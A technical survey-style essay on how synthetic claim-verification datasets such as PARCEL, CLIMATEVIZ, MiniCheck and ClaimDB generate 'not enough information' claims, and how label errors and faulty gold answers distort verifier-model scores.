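Demir and Canbaz conclude that verifiers struggle more with missing evidence than with contradiction, but wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If a claim labeled NEI actually follows from the decision, a verifier that correctly calls it supported adds to the false entailment rate. Demir and Canbaz report no human check of PARCEL's labels as a whole, but their other results give some idea of how many could be wrong.

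The seven models correctly recognised 97.8% of PARCEL's supported claims, so if a claim labelled NEI were plainly supported, nearly all the models should call it supported and be marked wrong. But six or more models were wrong on only 27 claims in the whole dataset. Even if all 27 were mislabelled NEI claims, they would make up about 3% of the NEI claims and explain about 3 of the 15.4 percentage points. This estimate assumes that accidental support is as easy to recognise as intended support, which may not be true.

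Llama accounts for more of the gap, since without it the false entailment rate falls from 15.4% to 9.9% for NEI claims but stays at 4.3% for refuted claims. Subtracting up to 3 points from the NEI rate for plainly wrong labels would leave roughly 7% against 4%. That still suggests a real weakness in most of the verifiers, but a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

Labels that careful readers would disagree about are harder to count. One of the claims that most models got wrong merely restates a traffic-law citation in plain English. The design of two NEI edits also makes their labels doubtful, because the evidence is the complete decision. If a claim says that the court cited a case and the decision doesn't cite it, a reader could reasonably call the claim refuted. If a claim says that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never mentions, a reader might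 even call the claim supported. The models labeled 5.4% of NEI claims as refuted, so not all of their errors involved accepting an unsupported claim.

Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no gap between the two labels. It may be a better verifier, but it also extracted the original notes and appears to have written PARCEL's claims. If so, it may have applied the same understanding of the labels when writing the claims and when verifying them.

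### When a vaguer claim is still true

Some generators try to create NEI claims by reducing the information in a claim rather than inserting more. *CLIMATEVIZ* (Su, Si and colleagues, 2025) used this method in building its 49,862 claims about 2,896 climate charts. Volunteers wrote true claims, and GPT-4o then produced refuted versions by reversing trends, exaggerating changes or swapping one measurement for another. An inference model compared each refuted version with the original claim and kept 20,148 of 23,190, which experts then reviewed.

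For NEI claims, Su and colleagues started with 200 examples written by hand and had GPT-4o produce more. Two experts checked every claim. The recipe included replacing specific details with broader ones and replacing one measurement with a related one. Three of their edits start from the claim "The average temperature anomaly in April 2015 in Florida was around +3°F" (an anomaly is the difference from a long-term average):

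| Original | Replacement | Does the original settle the new claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | a coastal region | Arguably yes, because Florida is one |
| April 2015 | 2015 | No, because one month doesn't determine the year's average |
| average | maximum | No, because an average doesn't determine a maximum |

Like Zhao and Flanigan's vaguer claims, the Florida edit probably has the wrong label, because it removes a detail without adding anything the source leaves open. The label makes more sense if the reader has to identify the "coastal region", because the claim doesn't say which one it is. But that unclear reference is a fault in the claim, and "supported" would be a reasonable answer for most verifiers.

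Changing "April 2015" to "2015" looks similar but is a sound edit. Florida is a coastal region, so what is true of Florida is true of at least one coastal region. April's average is only one of the twelve monthly figures that make up the year's average, so it doesn't determine the yearly figure. A generator told only to "make the claim more general" could produce either kind of edit. The NEI label also depends on the rest of the chart, since readers could work out the yearly figure from a chart with all twelve months.

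Another problem is that Su and colleagues swap measurements to make both refuted and NEI claims. For example, they replace "sunshine duration" with "cloud cover" to make a refuted claim, and "total precipitation" with "cloud cover" to make an NEI claim. If a chart doesn't show cloud cover, both new claims are normally NEI. The filter for refuted claims can't detect this reliably because it compares the new claim only with the original claim, not with the chart.

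Some swaps also produce nonsense that anyone can reject without looking at the chart. One refuted claim gives England's average maximum temperature in August 2021 as 186.6 *hours*, a figure that originally referred to sunshine.

An expert in climate science and language processing matched the label on 89.3% of 150 claims, using the chart and its caption. Among models asked only for a label, Gemini 2.5 scored highest, at 76.2%. OpenAI's o3 reached 84.6% when it also had to give its reasoning as structured facts. These scores combine all three labels, so they don't show how many of the expert's disagreements involved vague claims.

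### Errors outside the main point

A typical edit changes a number, a name or the direction of a trend, which is often the most noticeable part of the claim. A verifier might therefore do well by checking only that part. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, April 2026) tested this using claims whose main point is right but which contain an error elsewhere.

Suppose a claim makes several assertions, *c*₁ to *cₙ*, and *c*\* is the most prominent. A careful verifier and one that takes the shortcut follow different rules:

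- *Full check*: accept the claim only if the evidence supports every one of *c*₁ to *cₙ*.
- *Shortcut*: accept the claim if the evidence supports *c*\*.

If the edit makes *c*\* false, both rules reject the claim, so a test made of such edits can't distinguish them. If *c*\* remains true and another assertion is false, only the full check rejects the claim. Liu and colleagues call the second type of claim "compositionally infeasible". They use only two labels, feasible and infeasible.

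The false claims are edited versions of true claims from three existing datasets, which cover clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini built a three-layer graph by listing five facts stated in the evidence, combining them into three relationships, and combining those into three broader conclusions. It then falsified one relationship or conclusion and rewrote the claim to match, leaving the five facts unchanged.

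One of the trials accepts only Japanese women with HER2-positive breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The true claim gives the cancer type and tumour size, and the edited claim adds that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A verifier that checks only the medical criteria will accept it. GPT-5-mini's instructions required that no single sentence be enough to refute a claim, but the sentence limiting the trial to Japanese women refutes this one. The example tests whether a verifier checks every part of a claim, but it doesn't require combining pieces of evidence.

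Liu and colleagues tested eight commercial models, all of which did worse on the new claims than on the datasets' ordinary false claims. These are averages over the three datasets for four of the models:

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 93% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 93% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 83% | 89% | 72% |
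| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 88% | 70% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop, from 87% to 61% on charts. Some of the other drops were only two or three points, which could be due to chance because each dataset had about 200 claims.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look much more reliable on the new false claims, but they also reject far more true ones. Averaging each model's scores on true claims and new false claims puts all four models between 76% and 80%, so much of the difference between them seems to be in how readily they accept a claim.

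An experiment with prompts supports that reading. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part, it caught more of the new false claims but also rejected more true ones. Telling it to break the claim into parts first didn't remove the trade-off.

They also gave the models parts of the graphs. Listing the relevant basic facts did not consistently improve results, but adding the relationships between those facts helped, so finding the facts was apparently not the main difficulty. On trials and tables, adding the broader conclusions as well almost eliminated the errors, though a model that receives the correct conclusions has little left to work out.

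The new claims are longer than the ordinary ones, which might have made them harder. To check this, Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims per dataset in a longer, more formal style. The models rejected the rewritten claims about as often as the originals, so length alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

One author checked all the generated claims and rejected 13% to 16% in each dataset. Most of these were ambiguous, because the evidence neither clearly supported nor contradicted them. Fewer were accidentally compatible with the evidence. The author saw the graph and the intended error while checking, which makes it easier to agree that a claim is false.

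The results suggest another explanation for the gap in PARCEL. Changing "affirmed" to "reversed" alters the main point of a legal claim, whereas adding the length of a defendant's sentence or a citation leaves the main point supported. A verifier that checks only the main point would therefore miss more of PARCEL's NEI claims than its contradicted ones, even if it had no special difficulty with missing evidence. To separate the two explanations, a test would need to use the same side details in both contradicted and NEI claims. For example, the claim that the Veldmoor Bridge opened "after two years of delays" could be paired with one source in which the bridge opened on schedule and another that omits the schedule.

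### Removing the evidence instead

A generator can also make an NEI example by keeping the claim and removing the evidence that supports it. For example, if it deletes the sentence about the Veldmoor Bridge's opening, the source no longer shows whether the bridge opened in the 1930s. A verifier then can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone, which is also true of the symmetric test set built from FEVER.

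*MiniCheck* made this a standard way of generating training data in 2024, but the idea is older. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues removed sentences and phrases from the evidence in FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, then asked annotators whether the remaining text was still enough to check the claim. They chose removal over replacement because a new word could itself influence the verifier.

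Three small models trained on the original datasets detected missing evidence best when part of a date had been removed, but even then their accuracy was only 63%. When an adverb or similar modifier was missing, accuracy was 21%. Training on examples with removed evidence raised F1 by up to 17.8 points on this task and by up to 2.6 points on the ordinary tests.

#### Two sentences for every fact

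Removing a sentence can leave a claim supported, because the same information often appears elsewhere in the document. Suppose the article on the Veldmoor Bridge also says that the railway celebrated the bridge's fiftieth year of service in 1982. Without the sentence about 1932, a reader can still subtract 50 from 1982 and conclude that the bridge opened in the 1930s.

*MiniCheck* reduced this problem by having GPT-4 write the documents too, starting from about 400 claims on Wikipedia:

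1. GPT-3.5 split a claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document containing all the sentences, which therefore supports the whole claim.
4. GPT-4 wrote another document with one sentence left out.
5. GPT-4 checked whether the affected fact still followed from the other sentence in its pair and the claim's remaining facts. If it did, the new document was discarded.

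One claim is that a stadium in Tijuana has a capacity of 3,000. According to one sentence, the stadium held 1,500 people before a renovation, and according to another, the renovation doubled its capacity. A verifier needs both sentences to calculate the capacity of 3,000.

Even with this design, 53% of the documents with a missing sentence still supported the claim and had to be discarded. Removing sentences without checking the documents again therefore risks mislabelling a large share of the examples. The share could be higher for ordinary articles because they contain unplanned repetition, though that would depend on the article.

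Removing a sentence can also turn support into apparent contradiction. One of the reduced stadium documents omits the renovation but still says the stadium could "originally" hold 1,500 people. Some readers would call the claim of a 3,000-person capacity contradicted, while others would call it NEI because it may have changed. The difference doesn't matter for *MiniCheck*'s two labels, but a three-label test would need another check.

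A second version of the method starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarises part of an article in one sentence, which becomes the claim. The program then removes the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 decides after each removal which facts in the claim are still supported. Here the label comes from GPT-4's check, so removing a sentence that contributed nothing to the claim leaves it labelled as supported.

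*MiniCheck* also compared removing evidence with editing claims. For the edited claims, GPT-4 introduced errors into summary sentences and left the articles unchanged. A small model trained on 7,000 of those examples did worse than chance on the documents with missing sentences. A model trained on the same number of examples from the news-article method beat every existing verifier in the comparison on those documents, even though the documents came from the other version of the method. The test favours training on removed evidence because it uses the same kind of change, but it does show that training on edited claims may not enable a verifier to detect missing evidence.

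#### Sampling sentences from health articles

*Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method for health claims. GPT-4 summarised an article and split the summary into facts. A language model then filled in a table recording whether each sentence of the article supported each fact. To make an example, the program kept a random share of the sentences and picked a fact as the claim. It labelled the claim "true" if at least one of the kept sentences supported it and "false" if none did.

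"False" is a misleading name for the second label, because removing the evidence for a fact doesn't make it false. The correct label in a three-label test would usually be NEI. But Zhang and colleagues combined these examples with human-labelled claims from SciFact and PubHealth, another set of health claims. In that data, "false" meant that the evidence contradicted the claim or that fact-checkers had judged it false.

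The table also shows only whether each sentence supports a fact by itself. If two sentences support a fact only together, as in the stadium example, neither gets a tick, and the program labels the claim "false" even when it has kept both sentences. Zhang and colleagues found such a case in an article about a hoax report of Michael Jordan's death, where one fact in the summary followed only from several sentences together.

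Adding the synthetic examples raised the best F1 on SciFact from 0.741 to 0.792, but that result came from keeping 100% of the sentences, so no evidence was removed. The trained verifier labelled 98% of the true claims as true, but only two-thirds of the claims it labelled true were true. Since 216 of the 338 test claims are true, a program that always answered "true" would have an F1 of 0.78. The improvement therefore does little to show that the verifier learned to recognise missing evidence. On PubHealth, the best of ten settings with the largest training set raised F1 from 0.812 to 0.831, and four of the ten gave no improvement.

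## Generating claims from a known answer: ClaimDB, 2026

An edited claim can only be as reliable as the supported claim it started from, and in PARCEL and *SynClaimEval* a model also wrote the supported claim. ClaimDB starts from questions that people have already answered. Human annotators wrote these questions, and many require a calculation over thousands of records. Theologitis and colleagues released the dataset in January 2026, with 53,368 claims about 80 databases on subjects such as schools, crime, films and football. QACG had turned question-answer pairs into claims five years earlier, but a small model wrote its questions from short passages.

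### From a question to a gold answer

The questions come from BIRD, a 2023 benchmark for systems that translate plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each BIRD example has a question, a database and an SQL query that an annotator wrote to answer the question. Many have a short note on what a term or code means, such as "+" marking a molecule that causes cancer in a chemistry database.

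Theologitis and colleagues turned these examples into claims as follows:

1. They took the roughly 11,000 examples that BIRD has made public.
2. They kept a question only if its query sorts records, computes something like a count or an average, compares rows within groups, or joins at least three tables.
3. They ran each query to get the gold answer and dropped any answer with more than ten rows. About 6,500 questions were left.
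4. The language model gpt-5 wrote claims from each question and its gold answer, with a separate prompt for each label.
5. Three other models checked the claims, and any objection was enough to remove one.

The second step excludes simple lookups, such as the name of Seattle's mayor, which a verifier could answer by finding one record. But a query for films with the keyword "extremis" passes because it joins three tables, even though its answer may depend on only a few records.

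The average claim comes with a database of 11 tables and 4.6 million records. As text, that is about 110 million tokens, but models at the time accepted at most one or two million. A verifier therefore can't read the whole database and has to write its own queries.

### One prompt per label

The three prompts share most of their wording. This is how they differ:

| | Entailed | Contradicted | NEI |
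|---|---|---|---|
| Role given to gpt-5 | An "honest" spokesperson | A "misleading" spokesperson | A "neutral" spokesperson |
| Relation to the gold answer | Supported by it | "Factually incompatible" with it | Neither entailed nor contradicted by it |
| Test of success | Anyone who knows the answer would judge the claim true | Anyone who knows the answer would judge the claim false | Nobody could settle the claim, even with the answer and the whole database |
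| Claims per question | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | One | One | None |

For NEI claims, gpt-5 also received the database's schema, which lists the tables and columns and shows how they connect. Without it, gpt-5 would not have known what else the database contained, like the reader in the Veldmoor Bridge example who has only the gold answer.

The instruction for contradicted claims is stricter than those in MultiSynFact and *ScienceMeter*, which asked only for claims that the source doesn't support. A claim must be "incompatible" with the answer, so one that only goes beyond it doesn't qualify. All three ClaimDB prompts also require each claim to make sense on its own, without phrases such as "the answer". They instruct gpt-5 not to restate BIRD's note and to assume that the reader already knows it.

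Theologitis and colleagues tried prompts with different numbers of examples and settled on one example for entailed and contradicted claims. For NEI claims, they found that any example pushed gpt-5 towards particular patterns. This makes sense, because an entailed claim has to stay close to the answer, so an example mainly conveys format and style. An NEI claim can be about almost anything, so an example narrows the range of claims the model writes.

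Contradicted claims can also vary in many ways, though, and the example given for them may have narrowed their range too. The example uses an invented question about school districts with high graduation rates. In one of its three sample claims, a district "did not lead" the rankings, and in another, a district is "no longer among" the best. Negations like these were among the strongest signs of a contradicted claim in SNLI and FEVER, and both crowd workers and models copied SNLI's example about the dogs. It is unclear whether gpt-5 copied this example, because Theologitis and colleagues report no word counts and no claim-only test.

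### Five claims about California's schools

One of BIRD's questions asks which cities have the five lowest enrolments "for students in grades 1 through 12". Its query adds up the enrolment of each city's schools, sorts the cities from lowest to highest and keeps the first five. The gold answer is Coulterville, Pinecrest, Shaver Lake, Emigrant Gap and Hyampom. These are five of the claims that gpt-5 wrote from it, shortened and slightly reworded:

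| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| Entailed | Coulterville, Pinecrest, Shaver Lake, Emigrant Gap and Hyampom have the lowest K-12 enrolment in California |
| Contradicted | Lee Vining, Trona and Keeler are the three California cities with the lowest K-12 enrolment |
| NEI, out-of-schema | Most families in Hyampom choose homeschooling over public schools |
| NEI, counterfactual | If Pinecrest had gained another K-12 school in 2020, the city would have left the bottom five |
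| NEI, subjective | Emigrant Gap has a more nurturing learning environment than three of the other cities |

The gold answer lists the five cities with the lowest enrolment, which is enough to refute the contradicted claim about the lowest three. The three lowest cities must be among those five, and none of the cities in the claim is. The claim could be true only if all eight cities had the same enrolment. The gold answer gives names without numbers, so it can't rule out such a tie, but one is unlikely.

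The claim contains no sign that it is false, such as negation or odd phrasing, and its three places sound as plausible as Pinecrest. A reader would need to know the enrolment of small Californian towns to spot the error. In this respect it is a much better test claim than "swimming in a pool", the contradiction GPT-4 used most often.

#### Grades 1 to 12, or K-12?

The question is about grades 1 to 12, but the claims are about K-12, which includes kindergarten. BIRD's note for this question wrongly equates the two: "K-12 refers to students in grades 1 through 12." In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify the same error in three other BIRD questions about these schools.

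A reader who accepts the note will agree that the gold answer entails the first claim. A careful reader who has the question and answer but not the note should label both that claim and the contradicted one NEI, because counting kindergarten could change which cities come last.

Someone with the database doesn't need the note. The query adds up a column named "Enrollment (K-12)", so the claim describes the data more accurately than the question does. If gpt-5 had followed the question's wording and written about grades 1 to 12, the claim would have matched the gold answer, but the column behind that answer would not have been enough to establish the claim.

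The choice of calculation matters too. *SLM-SQL* (2025), which trains small models to write queries, shows drafts for this question that use enrolment for ages 5 to 17. One ranks individual schools, and another ranks cities by their largest school. An agent in *MARS-SQL* (2025) planned to join the tables and sort by enrolment, but didn't mention adding up enrolment across each city's schools. A verifier that made any of these choices could get a different list of cities and call the entailed claim contradicted.

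### Three kinds of NEI claim

ClaimDB has 23,984 NEI claims, more than either of the other labels. They come in three kinds:

- *Out-of-schema* claims (12,644) involve something the database doesn't record, such as homeschooling.
- *Counterfactual* claims (5,786) describe what would have happened under other circumstances.
- *Subjective* claims (5,554) express an opinion or a value judgement.

An out-of-schema label can be wrong because a schema lists table and column names but not the values stored in them. For example, the Californian database records "Continuation School" as a value in a column named "Educational Option Type". A generator given only the column's name might label a claim about continuation schools out-of-schema, even though a query could settle it.

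The opposite problem is that an out-of-schema claim can be so remote from the data that a verifier can reject it without searching. Theologitis and colleagues give two examples of out-of-schema claims for a database of crimes in Chicago. One is that the commander of the Central police district has a law degree from an Illinois university. The other is that crimes in that district disproportionately involve tourists. A verifier would have to look for information about victims before concluding that the database can't settle the claim about tourists, but hardly anyone would expect a crime database to list the commander's education.

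To find the harder claims, ClaimDB used an embedding model to measure how similar each claim was to its question and gold answer. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tourist claim had a similarity of 0.869, in the top quarter of out-of-schema claims, and the law degree claim had 0.798, in the bottom quarter. The test sets contain only counterfactual and out-of-schema claims from the top quarter, while the training set contains the full range.

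### Can a reader spot them without the database?

Counterfactual and subjective claims make up 47% of ClaimDB's NEI claims, and their wording may be enough to reveal the label. "The Veldmoor Bridge is the loveliest in the country" is NEI against its two-sentence source, and it would still be NEI against a complete engineering history. The label *f*(*c*, *E*) of a subjective claim *c* is the same for practically every *E*, so labeling the claim correctly doesn't show that a verifier examined the evidence.

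Counterfactual claims are a little less clear-cut because arithmetic can settle some of them, such as the claim that Pinecrest would have left the bottom five if it had enrolled 10,000 more students. But gpt-5's instructions exclude claims that the database can settle, so counterfactual claims in ClaimDB should nearly always be NEI.

The embedding step doesn't fix this problem, because it selects claims by topic and a counterfactual about Pinecrest's enrolment is on topic. The test sets make the problem worse, because Theologitis and colleagues balanced the three kinds of NEI claim. Each set has about 333 claims per label, and about 222 of the NEI claims are counterfactual or subjective, which is two-thirds instead of 47%.

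If a classifier without access to the database recognised all 222 of these claims by their form and labelled everything else contradicted, it would get 222 NEI claims and 333 contradicted claims right, for an accuracy of about 56%. Of the 30 models that Theologitis and colleagues tested with access to the database, 17 scored lower.

The near-chance accuracy of gpt-5-mini without the database probably doesn't count against this objection. A model that combined such a shortcut with sensible guesses would have done better, but gpt-5-mini's macro F1 was 0.253, well below the 0.33 or so expected from random guessing, which suggests that it gave most claims the same label. That label was probably NEI, because the prompt defines NEI as a lack of sufficient evidence in the database, and without the database a cautious model has no evidence for any claim. If gpt-5-mini answered NEI to almost every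 claim, its accuracy can't be used to judge whether some of them are recognisable.

Theologitis and colleagues ran this experiment to find out whether gpt-5-mini had memorised the facts, and it is a reasonably good test of that. To test for giveaway wording, someone would have to train a claim-only classifier on ClaimDB's training set and measure how many of each kind of NEI claim it recognises. Until then, scores on the out-of-schema claims alone would better measure whether a verifier can tell that evidence is missing, but the published results don't report those scores separately.

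It's also unclear whether opinions belong under NEI. When Niwa and colleagues labelled claims from language models, they put opinions in a separate group of statements that can't be fact-checked. A developer might well want a verifier to make that distinction, since more evidence could settle a claim about homeschooling but not one about nurturing environments.

### Three judges and the any-objection rule

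Before filtering, there were roughly 14,000 entailed, 19,000 contradicted and 28,000 NEI claims. This was too many to check by hand, so Theologitis and colleagues used a panel of three small judge models: Microsoft's Phi-4, xAI's grok-3-mini and Mistral's mistral-small. They excluded OpenAI's models because gpt-5 had written the claims, and language models tend to favour their own output.

Each judge received the question, the gold answer, the claim and its intended label. It answered whether the label was correct and whether the claim made sense on its own. For NEI claims, the judges also received the schema and answered two further questions, about whether the claim was in the right category and whether it exposed technical details such as column names. (Because gpt-5 had seen the schema, some column names had slipped into its claims, where they could help a verifier find the right table.)

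A claim survived only if no judge objected on any point. These are the shares that the panel flagged:

| Problem | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | 5.6% of all claims |
| Doesn't stand on its own | 1.7% of all claims |
| Exposes the schema | 11% of NEI claims |
| Wrong NEI category | 5% of NEI claims |

The panel removed about 14% of the claims in total. The any-objection rule is meant to be strict, and the judges were also told to answer "no" if they were unsure about a label. If each judge independently notices a bad claim 70% of the time, the three together catch 97% of bad claims. False alarms add up in the same way, so judges who each wrongly reject 2% of good claims will together reject nearly 6% of them. The 5.6% flagged for wrong labels could therefore be almost all good claims.

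#### What four out of four proves

To test the panel, PhD-level annotators checked 150 claims, half of them NEI. They found four with problems, and the panel had rejected all four. Theologitis and colleagues report this as 100% recall, but four cases are far too few to establish it. A panel that catches only half of all bad claims would still catch four out of four in one test out of 16. If *r* is the panel's true recall, the chance of catching all four is *r*⁴, and the usual exact 95% interval extends down to the value at which that chance is 2.5%:

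*r*⁴ = 0.025, so *r* ≈ 0.40

The result is therefore compatible with any recall between about 40% and 100%. To raise the lower bound to 90%, the panel would have to catch all 36 bad claims in a sample that contained 36. At four bad claims per 150, the annotators would need to check about 1,350 claims to find 36 bad ones.

The test is even less informative about labels, because the annotators found no wrong labels in the 150 claims, so the panel had none to catch. Finding none does support the view of Theologitis and colleagues that gpt-5 rarely makes mistakes when it writes claims from a known answer. If 5.6% of labels were wrong, the chance of finding none in a random 150 would be less than one in 5,000, so most of the claims that the panel rejected for wrong labels probably had correct labels.

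These checks all depend on the gold answer being correct. The judges were told to treat it as "the authoritative ground truth", and the annotators applied the same criteria. If BIRD's answer to a question is wrong, an entailed claim that repeats it will pass every check. Using judges from three companies reduces the risk that they share the same tendencies, but it doesn't protect against an error in the material all three receive.

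### When the gold answer is wrong

BIRD's answers are often wrong. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) audited a random 200 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's development set, which researchers use for testing. Two PhD students reviewed each example independently, and two professors settled their disagreements. The reviewers judged 68 examples (34%) to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues then extended the audit with an automated detector and estimated an error rate of about 37% for the whole set.

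Other audits of the same set give very different figures. Zhou and colleagues cite one that found errors in about 7% of examples and another that found them in about 50%. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 random examples. A 15-day manual review for *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 examples, or 27% of the set, most often by changing only the SQL. The auditors don't all count the same things as errors. For instance, Jin and colleagues include questions that leave it unclear whether to return a driver's name or ID number, an ambiguity that would matter less for a claim than for a query. The two students in the audit by Zhou and colleagues initially agreed on only 86% of the examples in a slightly larger set.

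Theologitis and colleagues acknowledge that ClaimDB inherits BIRD's errors. To limit these, they drew both of their test sets from the development set, which other researchers had put a lot of work into cleaning. The audits suggest that this didn't help enough. BIRD's team published a corrected edition in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found, so nearly a quarter of their sample was still wrong. The error rate among the questions behind ClaimDB could be higher or lower, since the filter selected those with more complicated queries.

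#### Entailed labels suffer most

A wrong answer doesn't affect every label equally. In Formula 1 results, a status such as "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished the race a lap behind the winner. Jin and colleagues found BIRD queries that leave these drivers out of the finishers. Suppose that 17 drivers finished a race, five of them a lap behind, so that the query returns 12. Three claims from this answer might be:

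| Claim | Intended label | Label the database warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve drivers finished the race | Entailed | Contradicted |
| More than 30 drivers finished the race | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Most of the finishers were happy with their cars | NEI | NEI |

When the query is faulty, a claim labelled contradicted is actually true only if gpt-5 happens to generate it with the real answer, 17, or a range that includes it. Far more values are wrong than right, so most contradicted labels stay correct. NEI labels hardly depend on the answer, so most of the label errors caused by faulty queries should be among the entailed claims.

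If a third of the gold answers were wrong and every entailed claim based on them were false, about a ninth of the labels in a balanced test would be wrong for this reason alone. The real figure is probably lower, because some faulty queries still return the right answer and a loosely worded claim can be true even if the answer behind it is slightly wrong.

A program can choose facts directly from the data, without human-written queries. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* does this for 434 OECD tables, which average more than 500,000 rows. Its algorithms select notable data points according to six patterns, and the selected points are turned into 78,503 claims in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. This method avoids errors caused by mistakes in BIRD-style queries, but its claims can cover only the kinds of facts that the six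 patterns describe.

### Results for 30 models

All 30 models in the test by Theologitis and colleagues are small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't indicate how today's strongest models would do. Each model could run SQL queries on the database and also received BIRD's note, where there was one. These are the results for nine of them, including the six most accurate. The false entailment rates follow from the published precision and recall:

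| Verifier | Accuracy | Entailed claims found | Contradicted claims found | NEI claims found | False entailment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 83% | 75% | 95% | 78% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 80% | 95% | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 80% | 93% | 67% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 69% | 83% | 87% | 6% |
| gpt-5-nano | 79% | 74% | 90% | 72% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74% | 67% | 69% | 86% | 6% |
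| Nemotron 3 Nano | 67% | 65% | 60% | 75% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 31% | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37% | 6% | 5% | 98% | 2% |

Qwen3 1.7B, one of the worst verifiers, has the lowest false entailment rate. It rarely labels an unsupported claim as entailed because it rarely labels any claim as entailed. The false entailment rate is therefore useful only alongside the share of entailed claims that a verifier labels correctly.

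Averaged over all 30 models, F1 was 0.51 for entailed claims, 0.49 for contradicted claims and 0.61 for NEI claims. The NEI score is highest mostly because weak models use NEI as a default. A program that always answered NEI would have an F1 of 0.5 on that label and 0 on the others.

The strongest models instead tended to answer NEI too rarely. gpt-5-mini almost never answered NEI when the evidence settled a claim, but it missed 22% of the NEI claims. Judging from its precision and recall, it labelled roughly two-thirds of the missed claims as contradicted. It may have treated missing evidence as disproof, as many professional fact-checkers do. Theologitis and colleagues conclude that commercial models are too reluctant to answer NEI and open ones too ready to. Their table includes exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found 87% of the NEI claims and still got most of the others right.

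#### Mistaken verifiers or mistaken answers?

The three most accurate models correctly identified 93% to 95% of contradicted claims but no more than 80% of entailed ones. In the test, gpt-5-mini missed more than a fifth of the entailed claims, and it must have labeled nearly all of those as contradicted, because it so rarely answered NEI by mistake.

Wrong gold answers would produce this pattern, but so would bad queries by the verifier, so the scores alone can't show whose query was wrong. If the verifier wrote a better query than BIRD's annotator, it would find an "entailed" claim false and lose a point, while most contradicted claims would still look false. If the verifier wrote a bad query, its wrong result would also conflict with a true claim and with most false ones.

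Queries from gpt-5-mini ran successfully 93% of the time and those from Claude Haiku 4.5 99% of the time. Failed queries were no more common when the verdict was wrong, so faulty SQL syntax explains few of the errors. If a third of the entailed claims were really false, a perfect verifier would agree with only about two-thirds of the entailed labels, but the best models agreed with 80%. Either fewer labels are wrong than BIRD's error rate suggests, or the models sometimes repeat the annotators' mistakes, which is easy to do when the prompt contains a misleading note.

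Database experts could resolve this by reviewing the entailed claims that several strong models label contradicted. In the public test set, gpt-5-mini labels only about 75 entailed claims this way. Until then, a verifier's accuracy on ClaimDB partly measures how well it reproduces BIRD's answers, and a model that made no mistakes could score well below 100%.

### Ways to make an NEI claim

ClaimDB's three kinds of NEI claim bring the number of methods in use since 2015 to nine. Only pairing a claim with another text and removing its evidence let the same claim appear elsewhere with a different label, so these two offer the best protection against giveaway wording. Every method has its own way of failing:

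| Method | Used by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write a claim, then search for evidence | FEVER | The search may miss a sentence that settles the claim |
| Add a plausible detail | SNLI, *SynClaimEval*, PARCEL | The source may imply the detail or rule it out |
| Mention a citation or argument that the document lacks | PARCEL | A complete document arguably refutes the claim |
| Make a supported claim vaguer | Zhao and Flanigan, Su and colleagues | The source often still entails it |
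| Pair a claim with a different text | QACG, Wright and colleagues | The text may settle the claim, or be obviously irrelevant |
| Remove the supporting evidence | Atanasova and colleagues, *MiniCheck* | Other sentences may still support the claim |
| Use a concept missing from the schema | Theologitis and colleagues | The concept may appear in the data itself |
| Describe a hypothetical event | Theologitis and colleagues | The "if" form gives the label away |
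| Express an opinion | Theologitis and colleagues | The label is the same whatever the evidence |

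## What a reader must know to check a label

Anyone who checks generated claims can catch some of these faults and not others, depending on what they have in front of them and what they already know. The reader may be an annotator, a judge model or the verifier under test. Four things can change the verdict:

| What the reader has | How it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | It is the only thing that can settle all three labels | The reader may miss the one sentence that matters |
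| The gold answer | The reader can reject a false claim without redoing the work | The answer may be wrong, or have no bearing on the claim |
| The intended label | Checking goes faster | The reader may agree without really checking |
| Background knowledge | The reader can see what the evidence implies | The reader may rely on facts that aren't in the evidence |

### False claims that sound right

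A reader who has the gold answer can immediately reject ClaimDB's false claim about Lee Vining, Trona and Keeler, but otherwise has to query the database or rely on how plausible the claim sounds. Judge models without the gold answer tend to accept claims. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that they are often better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much it helps a judge model to have the answer. They collected 1,200 answers from six language models to 200 questions in maths, reasoning and finance. Three analysts marked each answer with the help of a human-written solution, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority. Five of the models then judged the same answers under three conditions: with no solution, with a solution the judge had written itself, and with the human-written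 one. These are the agreement scores for three of the judges, where 1 is perfect agreement with the analysts:

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No solution | Its own solution | Human solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
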